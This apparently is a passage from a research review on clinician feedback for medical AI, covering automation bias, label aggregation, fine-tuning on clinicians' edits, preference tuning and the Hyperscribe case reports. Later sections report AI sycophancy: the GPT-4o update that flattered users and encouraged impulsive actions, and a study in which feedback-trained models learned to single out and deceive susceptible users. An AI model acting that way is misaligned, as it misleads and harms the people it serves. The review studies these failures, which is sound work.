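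Advice from a less accurate AI can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded an estimate before seeing AI advice, and the researchers checked whether the advice moved the estimate across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the advice changed a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times and a right judgement to a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but the estimates that resulted from them were further from the truth when pathologists were under time pressure.

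Experienced clinicians are also more likely to reject good advice. In Yi and colleagues' study, when the AI's prediction differed from the first diagnosis, professors adopted the prediction 65.8% of the time, senior residents 84.0% and junior residents 79.7%. With AI support, professors were 89.7% accurate and senior residents 93.8%, while the AI alone was 95.0% accurate. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, found that examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A vendor that gave extra weight to senior doctors' disagreements would be better protected from the model's errors, but would also collect more mistaken objections.

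It is less clear how often any of this happens in routine care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but if doctors followed the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss it.

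### Why a later judgement is not an independent label

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

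CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA was also right, so those reversals look like ordinary inconsistency. Physicians kept their answer 65% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong, and switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right.

Among physicians who were right when CORA was wrong, those who thought a citation supported CORA's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The citations may have persuaded them, but physicians who had already accepted CORA's answer may also have judged its citations more favorably. The experiment did not assign good and bad citations at random, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

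To see how these rates affect labels, suppose a system decides whether each of 1,000 images shows a polyp and gets 100 wrong. A clinician judging alone is correct on 80% of the images the system gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. She then sees the system's answers and changes her mind at the rates in Chanda and colleagues' study.

| | Before seeing the output | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
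| Wrong outputs she marks as wrong | 80 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Correct outputs she marks as wrong | 180 of 900 | 64 of 900 |
| Share of her labels that are correct | 80% | 89% |
| Share of outputs she agrees with | 74% | 88% |

The later labels confirm 48 of the system's errors instead of 20, so retraining on them would correct fewer errors, even though they are more accurate on average. The clinician's agreement with the system also rises by 14 points, although the system has not changed. A hospital that compared agreement before and after a change in its interface could mistake this rise for an improvement in the model.

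*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the polyp example is too optimistic in assuming that the clinician and the system find different cases difficult. When the AI suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong answer in 56.9% of cases. When the researchers hid the suggestion, physicians still did so in 40.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, all of the matching errors would have looked like automation bias. If 40% of the system's 100 errors in the polyp example were also the clinician's own, her first judgements would catch only 60 of them.

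Asking clinicians how sure they are doesn't solve this if they answer after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reread mammograms with AI and explained any changes. When they changed only their confidence and not their classification, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest weighting labels by the rater's confidence, which would work poorly if that confidence came from trusting the model.

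Clinicians may keep a mistaken view of an AI system even after seeing how patients respond to treatment. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond well to a drug and those who would not. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

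### When the clinician's view comes first

Clinicians also influence models. Lopez and colleagues gave language models 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, either alone or with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and ran each case 20 times per condition. They instructed the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

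The expert version of the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. It raised the share of runs in which the model also listed that diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the gain was significant in all 21 configurations. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning, but a model could also have achieved it by copying the list, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The misleading version left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. It lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with significant losses in 14 configurations. The losses varied widely between models, from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

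The models also repeated harmful suggestions. On average, 32.1% of the proposed steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. A medical student drafted the misleading steps and a clinician reviewed them, so these figures don't measure how often real clinicians' input would have this effect.

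In a further test, a simulated clinician argued with GPT-5 about its diagnosis. Without extended reasoning, when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician was right, it switched to the right diagnosis in 86.4% of cases. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it kept the right one in 54.3%. With more reasoning, it switched in 26.3% of the first group of cases and kept the right diagnosis in 93.8% of the second. The extra reasoning made the model more resistant to good arguments as well as bad ones, so resistance alone should not be treated as a sign of safety.

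The main lesson for feedback is that a clinician's agreement with a model means little once the model has been shown the clinician's opinion. The share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after it was shown the expert's list. A doctor who types her suspicions into a chatbot and then clicks "agree" may be approving her own ideas. Unlike open sycophancy, this is hard to notice because the model presents the borrowed diagnoses as independent analysis.

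Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident. This recovered most or all of the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models they tested and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Another remedy was to keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. Across all the models, this filter cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it kept only about 73% of the helpful steps.

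### Recording judgements before anyone sees the answer

The most direct way to keep a model's output from influencing a clinician's judgement is to have her record an answer before she sees the output. That answer can serve as an independent label, and comparing it with her final answer shows how she used the model's advice. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend the opposite order, in which the model answers before it sees the clinician's reasoning. Software can follow both recommendations by storing the clinician's first answer and the model's answer before showing either one to the other.

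Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion still appear to benefit from it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first takes extra time, but a hospital could limit this by asking for a first judgement in only a random sample of cases.

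This method works for a polyp or a risk estimate, where the clinician can answer in a few seconds. For drafted notes, it is practical only as an occasional check, like the brief notes for one encounter in 20 described earlier.

AI recommendations could come with cues about their reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models' ratings. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light would also mislead physicians if the rating models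 shared the original model's error. Deliberate errors may be easier for other models to spot than natural ones.

Explanations seem less promising. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI advice.

### Several raters and adjudication

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. With five raters, it is right in 94.2%. If all of them make the same errors, the majority is right in 80% of cases however many raters there are.

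Adjudication saves effort by sending only the cases where raters disagree to another reviewer. If two raters are each 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of cases and are both wrong on 4%. An adjudicator who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly brings the final labels to 92.8% accuracy, but never sees the cases that both raters got wrong. If the raters share all their errors, they are both wrong on 20% of cases and the adjudicator has none to review.

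How a study handles disputed cases also affects its results. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two otologists agreed completely, and did not record how many they excluded. Their test set probably lacks many of the ambiguous images that clinicians find hardest, so the reported accuracies may overstate accuracy in ordinary practice. Lopez and colleagues took the more severe of two differing harm ratings. This deliberate bias toward severity is sensible for a safety test but would exaggerate the average harm.

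Sylolypavan and colleagues argue that there may be no "super expert" whose judgement should settle disputes. Their evidence is indirect, because the consultants were anonymous and the researchers could not tell who was senior. They relied instead on how well each consultant's model performed. An experienced adjudicator who can reread the chart and hear both sides might still do better than a vote.

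### Estimating each rater's error rates

The Dawid-Skene model uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how reliable each rater is, without needing to know the right answers in advance. It assumes that each case has a true class and that each rater has fixed probabilities of giving each label when the truth is a particular class. For case i, the probability that the true class is j is proportional to:

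pⱼ · ∏ₖ eₖ(j, yᵢₖ)

pⱼ is the overall frequency of class j, and yᵢₖ is the label that rater k gave to case i. eₖ(j, y) is the probability that rater k gives the label y when the true class is j, and ∏ₖ is the product over all raters. An analyst usually starts from the majority vote, uses it to estimate the frequencies and error rates, then recalculates the probabilities of the true classes. The analyst repeats these two steps with the new probabilities until the values settle.

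The method can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose faulty and sound notes are equally common, rater A is right 95% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls a note faulty, and B and C call it sound. A's verdict multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the other two verdicts each divide them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The final odds of a fault are about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%.

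This multiplication is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose instead that A and B never check the medication list, but C always does. They review 100 notes, of which 40 have obvious faults, 40 are sound and 20 have medication errors.

| Notes | A | B | C | Estimated class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with obvious faults | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| 40 sound | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
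| 20 with medication errors | Sound | Sound | Faulty | Sound |

When it starts from the majority vote, the procedure converges on estimates that A and B are perfect and that C wrongly objects to 20 of 60 sound notes. These estimates are wrong, because C is the only rater who made no mistakes, but they reproduce the observed pattern exactly, so a check of the model's fit would not detect the error. Adding more raters with A's habit, or several clinicians who had all seen the same draft, would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

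Labels from outside the group can settle the dispute. A reviewer who compared ten of the 20 disputed notes with recordings of the visits would see that C was right. It therefore makes sense to audit the objections of a rater whom the model scores badly before giving them less weight. If C also skipped the medication list, there would be no dispute to investigate, and reviewers would find the errors only by checking notes that everyone had accepted.

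### When both clinicians are right

Clinicians can disagree without either being wrong. Two doctors may both believe that a patient has a 15% risk of deterioration, yet one wants an alert and the other doesn't, because they weigh missed cases against false alarms differently. If one doctor's threshold for an alert is 10% and the other's is 20%, each answer is correct by that doctor's own standard. The Dawid-Skene model would still count at least one of them as an error, because it assumes a single true answer.

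The Glasgow study may contain differences of this kind. Of two consultants whose grades were highly learnable, one gave the middle grade to 2 of the 60 snapshots and the other to 22. The models trained on their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.27 on the outside data. Sylolypavan and colleagues say that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that a majority vote can erase them.

An organ or lesion on a scan can have more than one plausible boundary, even when the image is good. Zhu suggests that in such cases a system should represent the disagreement, ask a question specific to the task, or refer the case for adjudication. The right boundary may depend on its purpose, since a surgeon planning an operation and a researcher measuring growth can tolerate different errors.

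A feedback form can make these cases easier to recognise by asking separately what the patient's risk is and whether the system should have alerted the doctor. The hospital can eventually check the risk estimates against outcomes, at least across many patients. Whether the system should have sent an alert also depends on staffing, available treatment and how many false alarms the doctor will accept. If clinicians on two wards give similar risk estimates but want different alerts, the hospital can set a different alert threshold for each ward without changing the model.

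## Training experiments with edits and ratings

When a clinician makes a mistake in editing one patient's note, a model trained on that edit can repeat the mistake for many other patients. To measure this, researchers train copies of the same model on different versions of the feedback and compare the results. Vendors don't publish the notes that clinicians have edited, so most of the experiments below use edits or preferences that researchers simulated or constructed.

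### Edits the model could not have made

Jeong and colleagues, whose method for reversing ungrounded edits appeared earlier, ran the most detailed experiment on edited notes. They began with 30,000 real encounters in which clinicians had edited a commercial scribe's drafts. The encounters took place between 2023 and 2026 at several US institutions and covered more than 50 specialties. They studied the assessment and plan, the section where a clinician interprets the findings and sets out what to do next.

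Their estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit is based on fairly weak evidence. A language model flagged 57% of the notes. One author then reviewed 20 encounters and found that 80% were correctly flagged, and 57% × 80% is 45.6%. With a sample of 20, the share of correct flags could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the language model missed. Even 33% would be a serious problem for training. Other sections of the note may contain fewer such edits, though, because clinicians probably add most of their own reasoning in the assessment and plan.

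The study's filters use the three labels described earlier. "Global" edits are those most clinicians would make, and "personal" edits reflect individual taste. Clinical edits include correcting a fact, adding something the draft left out, cutting unnecessary detail, making a vague term specific and changing how certain a statement sounds. The table applies these labels to four invented examples.

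| Edit | Clinical content? | In the model's input? | Global or personal? | What the filters do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin", which a nursing note mentions | Yes | Yes | Global | Both keep it |
| The doctor adds a test result that she heard by phone | Yes | No | Global | Both reverse it |
| The doctor adds a normal blood pressure from the chart, as she always does | Yes | Yes | Personal | Only the stricter one reverses it |
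| A paragraph becomes a list of bullet points | No | Not applicable | Personal | Only the stricter one reverses it |

### Simulating a clinician's edits

The researchers could not use the real edits for a public experiment, so they built a substitute from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, an older version of the intensive-care database that Adam and colleagues used. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, used each patient's earlier notes to draft the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

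GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits. It compared each draft with the summary a real clinician had written for that admission and changed the draft's clinical content to match. In a separate step, it matched the clinician's style, for example by using the same abbreviations and grouping problems in the same order. The dataset is semi-synthetic because the edits are simulated but the facts they add come from real summaries.

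Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the edits, with three of them judging each one. They found all 25 reasonable. They judged that 21 agreed with the real summary, and the other four didn't change any clinical content.

Each edit may be realistic, but real clinicians would probably edit less. Qwen's drafts in the training set averaged 107 words before editing and 305 afterwards, even though GPT-5.5 was instructed to keep the length about the same. Busy clinicians are unlikely to triple the length of a draft, and those in the UC Davis pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without changing anything. Raw edits from real clinicians might therefore do less damage than these did, because each note would contain fewer additions the model could not have known about.

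### More agreement, less accuracy

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train each of the three models on edited versions of its own drafts. They measured agreement with clinicians using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in a generated summary with those in the clinician's. The test set was 100 admissions for which clinicians had already checked every statement in the real summary against the earlier notes. Before scoring, the researchers removed the unsupported statements from the real summaries so that a model's score would not rise if its summary happened to include them.

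They measured grounding in several ways, including an accuracy score from 1 to 5 and the share of a summary's statements that the earlier notes supported. The table shows the results for two of the models, with all accuracy scores converted to the five-point scale.

| Model and training data | Agreement (MEDCON, 0 to 1) | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untuned | 0.229 | 2.32 | 86% |
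| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 80% |
| Gemma, ungrounded edits reversed | 0.355 | 3.16 | 88% |
| Qwen, untuned | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90% |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75% |
| Qwen, ungrounded edits reversed | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88% |

Training on raw edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. Llama's agreement with clinicians rose from 0.290 to 0.363, for example, while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A vendor that tracked only agreement would have concluded that all three models had improved.

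Reversing the ungrounded edits before training kept almost all of the gain in agreement for Gemma and Qwen. Gemma's accuracy rose well above its starting level, and Qwen's returned almost to its starting level.

These percentages understate the extra checking clinicians would have to do, because the tuned models also write more. Qwen's summaries grew from an average of 109 words to 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on filtered ones. If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, a summary from the raw-edit model contains about six times as many unsupported statements as one from the untuned model, and a summary from the filtered-edit model contains more than twice as many. Whether a fuller summary is worth these additional unsupported statements depends on how reliably the clinician who signs it will catch them.

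The researchers also trained the models on the clinicians' own summaries, without simulated editing, and grounding still got worse on every measure for all three models, so the simulated editor can't be the only cause. Hospital clinicians learn things from patients and colleagues that never get recorded in the notes, and they include them in their summaries. This limits the earlier remedy of training on notes that clinicians write without seeing the model's draft. Those notes are free of the model's influence, but they are safe training targets only if the clinicians worked from the same information as the model.

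### How much depends on the filter

In a further experiment with Qwen, the researchers reversed only some of the ungrounded edits that the filter had identified.

| Ungrounded edits reversed | Agreement (MEDCON) | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 2.72 |
| All | 0.371 | 3.32 |

This is the best evidence in the study that ungrounded edits caused the loss of accuracy, because accuracy rose at every step while agreement barely changed. Jeong and colleagues take the gradual improvement as a sign that an imperfect filter is still worth using. They are right, but reversing three quarters of the edits recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the edits that a filter misses can still reduce accuracy considerably.

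The choice of model for the filter also matters. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5, Gemma's accuracy fell from 3.16 to 2.68 and Qwen's from 3.32 to 2.85. Both were still better than with raw edits. GPT-5.5 may be better at the task, or it may have recognised edits more easily because it had made them itself. In the second case, a filter would probably do somewhat worse on real clinicians' edits than in the main results.

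The stricter filter, which also reversed personal edits, gave Qwen and Llama their best grounding scores but smaller gains in agreement. This result is hard to interpret because the labelling model's labels for which edits were personal matched experts' labels only about as often as chance (52%). The stricter filter probably discarded some improvements that most clinicians would want.

Nurse practitioners also compared the tuned models' summaries with the untuned model's for ten admissions, without knowing which was which. They judged the untuned model better grounded than the raw-edit model in eight of the ten. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the two models were equally good, so this result supports the automatic scores but would not be convincing alone. The model trained with the basic filter was better grounded than the untuned one in three cases, equal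 in six and worse in one. The model trained with the stricter filter was better in five, equal in one and worse in four.

The public database may also lack notes that the original clinicians could read, in which case some edits only appear ungrounded. The tuned models are small by current standards, and a larger one might produce less invented content. No clinician used the tuned models in practice. Most authors list Abridge as an affiliation, and the company also helps to fund the Carnegie Mellon lab. A scribe vendor wouldn't obviously want to publish the finding that nearly half of edited notes contain ungrounded edits, so bias toward that finding is less likely. But the 30,000 encounters are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the figure.

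### Where preference tuning helped

Jeong and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Savage, Ma and colleagues provide the clearest clinical comparison of supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024). They trained two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on five kinds of clinical task. For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses a rejected answer for every question. They later published the study in a journal as *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025). The table uses figures from the 2024 preprint, with the result for Llama 3 first in each cell and Mistral second.

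| Task | Untuned | Fine-tuned | With DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection in a description (F1) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Find the cause of low sodium from laboratory values (F1) | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.27, 0.16 |
| Answer medical exam questions (correct) | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note (rating, 1 to 5) | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
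| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a patient's message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Fine-tuning alone was enough for the urinary infection task, where the criterion was simple. Neither fine-tuning nor DPO had a clear effect on the sodium task. DPO produced statistically significant gains on the exam questions, the summaries and choosing who should answer a message, but it helped only Llama 3 on urgency.

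Savage and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches simple associations between words, while the contrast with a wrong answer helps a model to recognise more complex patterns. That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the DPO models also had an extra round of training and no comparison group had the same amount of extra fine-tuning. For the patient messages, the contrast added no information. Each message needed either a doctor or a medical assistant, so the correct label already determined the rejected one.

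The gain on summaries needs particular caution because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. A much smaller model from the Llama 2 family wrote the rejected summaries, so training pushed the models to write like GPT-4.

More importantly for clinician feedback, nobody in this study rated or edited a system's output during care. The rejected exam answers were randomly chosen wrong options. One doctor labelled all the patient messages, so the models learned his standard for what counts as urgent, which other doctors may not share. The study does show that a few thousand examples or fewer can be enough to change a small model's performance, and a single hospital could collect that many.

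Preference tuning can also teach a model not to invent earlier scans in radiology reports. Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones, so their reports contain phrases like "unchanged since the previous examination". A model that sees only the current scan can learn to produce these phrases without the information needed to verify them. This is the same problem as the ungrounded edits, because the human author had information that the model lacks. According to *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a 2025 review, Banerjee and colleagues used DPO on pairs selected with GPT-4, and the model learned to avoid inventing earlier scans without losing clinical accuracy. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, also reports that preference tuning leads to fewer invented findings and better-structured radiology reports than fine-tuning alone.

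### When the model learns the style

Preference pairs rarely target one known fault. Because expert comparisons are expensive, medical developers often use an existing expert answer as the preferred one and a model's own attempt as the rejected one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examined this practice for models that answer questions about medical images and write chest X-ray reports. It found that DPO mostly rewarded the style of the expert answers and gave little weight to medical phrases.

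Suppose radiologists always write "heart size normal", while the model always writes "the heart appears to be of normal size". A system could identify the preferred report in every pair from phrasing alone, without learning how to assess heart size. The paper reports this pattern, in which the model gets better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones while its clinical accuracy stalls.

A signed note and the draft it came from would form the same kind of pair. In the simulated dataset, the edited version was on average much longer than the draft and followed the clinician's habits of layout and abbreviation. DPO on those pairs could train a model to favor longer notes. It would probably also reward the ungrounded additions, since they appear only in the preferred version. As far as these studies show, no one has published a test of DPO on filtered clinical edits, but filtering seems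 at least as necessary for DPO as for fine-tuning.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to pairs that differ in something clinically important. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* describes an earlier method, MMedPO, that does this with a score for clinical relevance, but argues that it still doesn't solve the problem.

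Even when the preferred answers are simply the correct ones, training can improve the objective much more than the accuracy. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical model with only about 0.1 billion parameters. The gap between the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers widened sharply, but accuracy changed little. This can happen because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40% already chooses correctly. Shifting those probabilities to 95% and 5% greatly improves the training statistics but doesn't change the answer. *MedLLM* concludes that, at this size, DPO sharpens distinctions the model can already make and doesn't add knowledge.

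*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), which includes DPO among its methods, describes a similar gap between algorithmic improvement and the quality of clinical decisions. A vendor's report that its model now ranks clinicians' preferred answers higher is therefore weak evidence that the model is more useful to them.

### Training on approval

A thumbs-up records only approval, so it is less informative than an edit, which shows what a clinician wanted changed. The best-documented case of training on thumbs-ups going wrong involved the general public rather than clinicians. In the ChatGPT update described earlier, which OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

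OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the added reward for thumbs up probably amplified the problem. But the same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's account does not compare versions with and without each change, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

A small rise in approval can come with a large loss of accuracy. Suppose one user in ten starts from a false belief, and these users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. A model that switches from always correcting them to always agreeing gains only three percentage points in overall approval, but gives a wrong answer in a tenth of all conversations. In a trial that measured approval, this would look like an improvement. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, whose results could have contradicted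 the good ratings.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help with flattery, which people can tire of, but it would do less about errors that users never discover. For example, a doctor could be satisfied with an AI scribe for years without noticing that it leaves out symptoms.

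OpenAI also notes that a thumb down usually means something went wrong. For a hospital, this suggests that a thumb down is a good reason to open the record and look for a fault, but a thumb up is poor evidence that the output was correct.

### From simulated users to real ones

Researchers had warned of this danger before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to maximise positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad outputs, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler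 manipulation.

Behaviour aimed at 2% of users is hard to find by sampling. An audit of 50 randomly chosen conversations would miss all of those users more than a third of the time. The experiment used simulated users and models that are now dated, so it mainly showed what could happen. The GPT-4o update later confirmed part of the warning, but OpenAI described a general tendency to please and did not mention the model singling out susceptible people.

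Later evidence from real users is suggestive but indirect. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes a study in which researchers affiliated with Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs up than the baseline. Tahseen repeats the researchers' warnings that people who leave feedback aren't typical and that the study can't confirm that anyone was harmed. Some users rated these conversations favorably, but the study did not test what happens when a developer trains on those ratings.

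Tahseen, a psychiatrist, compares the problem with what clinicians call collusion, which means accepting a patient's account without checking it against anything else. In her view, three conditions produce something similar in an AI system:

- nobody has assessed how reliable the person giving the input is
- training rewards agreement with that person
- nothing checks the input against other evidence

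She recommends involving clinicians in the design of preference data, but acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether this helps.

None of these studies trained a model on clinicians' approval, so it isn't known whether clinicians' ratings would produce the same effect. Clinicians have an advantage over the general public as raters because they can often check an answer and are less likely to want emotional support from software that writes notes. But the experiments on automation bias show that they accept many wrong outputs, and they may approve of a false statement because it is useful. For example, the Irvine neurosurgeon wants notes to mention physical therapy to satisfy insurers. A scribe trained on that surgeon's approval could learn to mention the therapy even for patients who never had it.

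Few people give feedback, which adds to the risk. If Abridge had trained on the comments that Dai and colleagues studied, 55 physicians would have shaped the notes of all 470. Some people may also deliberately submit false feedback, which is another reason to limit any one account's influence on training.

More specific questions would make ratings depend less on how appealing the writing is. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, which doesn't concern medicine, replaces a single score with weighted yes-or-no items about the answers being compared, such as whether one of them ignored a constraint in the question. A system rewarded only for telling answers apart can rely on superficial differences or even rank them backwards, so the method also checks the items against answers with a known ranking. In the paper's experiments, training with this method worked better than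 training with scores from a much larger reward model. For a scribe, one item could be whether every dose in the note matches the recording, which doesn't depend on whether the doctor likes the prose.

### Sycophancy in medical answers

Recent tests of medical sycophancy mostly examine how a language model responds to someone with a mistaken belief. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses two versions of this test. In one, the medical question contains a false claim. In the other, the user argues with the model after it answers. Another model then judges whether each wrong answer adopted the user's claim.

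A wrong answer that matches the user's claim isn't always sycophantic, because the model might have made the same mistake without that claim. Similarly, in the simulated consultations described earlier, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI even when they could not see its suggestion. To attribute an error to the user's influence, a tester needs to know how the model answers the same question without the false claim.

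*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) varies the strength of the patient's belief when testing a model's diagnoses. It cites earlier work by Christophe and colleagues, who found that larger models resist sycophancy better, although reasoning models may construct a justification for the user's false belief. A patient would find this harder to recognise than simple agreement, because the answer would look carefully argued.

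These tests mainly use messages that patients or other members of the public might type. The closest equivalent for clinicians is the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, in which a simulated clinician argued with GPT-5 and sometimes persuaded it to abandon a correct diagnosis. All of these experiments test finished models, so they show how often a model gives in but not whether training on users' ratings made it more likely to do so. Testing that would require comparing two copies of a medical model, one trained with the ratings and one without.

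*The Patient Is Always Right?* cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer more often endorsed users' incorrect beliefs. This is a reason for caution about training on soothing rewrites of doctors' answers, as in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*. If a rewrite changed "go to the emergency department tonight" to "try not to worry, but do get this checked soon", training on it would make the model less likely to give the doctor's instruction. A developer could reduce this risk by having a clinician confirm that each rewrite keeps every warning in the original.

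## Case reports of complete feedback loops

The training experiments changed models that nobody used in patient care. Case reports can cover the whole loop, in which people use a system, complain about it, get a changed version and use that. The people who write these reports have usually built the system or run the project. In the three clinical cases below, other things changed alongside the revisions based on feedback, so it is hard to tell how much effect the feedback had.

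### Comments on Hyperscribe

Between September and December 2025, Canvas Medical collected 107 comments from early users of Hyperscribe and linked each one to a record of its team's investigation. In a study funded by the company, Shah and colleagues followed several complaints through to a change in the software.

The clearest example is the note, mentioned earlier, that attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Hyperscribe transcribes the audio, picks out instructions such as adding a diagnosis, fills in the details of each instruction, and enters the result in the chart. Because the software logs every stage, the team could see that the error arose at the stage that picks out instructions. They rewrote the prompt for that stage to distinguish between patients, clinicians and relatives, and left the other stages unchanged. Eight of the 107 comments concerned this kind of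 error, and only two of those eight came after the team had introduced the new prompt and switched to another speech-to-text service.

The drop from six comments to two suggests the repair worked, but it doesn't show which change helped. Canvas's benchmark could not test the new speech-to-text service, because its cases contain transcripts rather than audio. The fault was also probably more common than eight comments suggest. One clinician who reviewed notes for the benchmark reported many cases where Hyperscribe had recorded a doctor's own anecdote as the patient's history.

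Some fixes needed no benchmark, such as the separate play, pause and stop buttons the team added when users complained that they couldn't stop a paused recording. But Shah and colleagues list only six such improvements among 19 investigation outcomes. In seven cases the team explained to the customer how the software was meant to work, and the other six were requests for customisation or new features. Their example of a problem that needed longer research is "cross-patient data contamination", the cause of which was still unclear. One comment about a patient's data appearing in another's record matters more than a dozen about layout, but they all have equal weight in a simple count.

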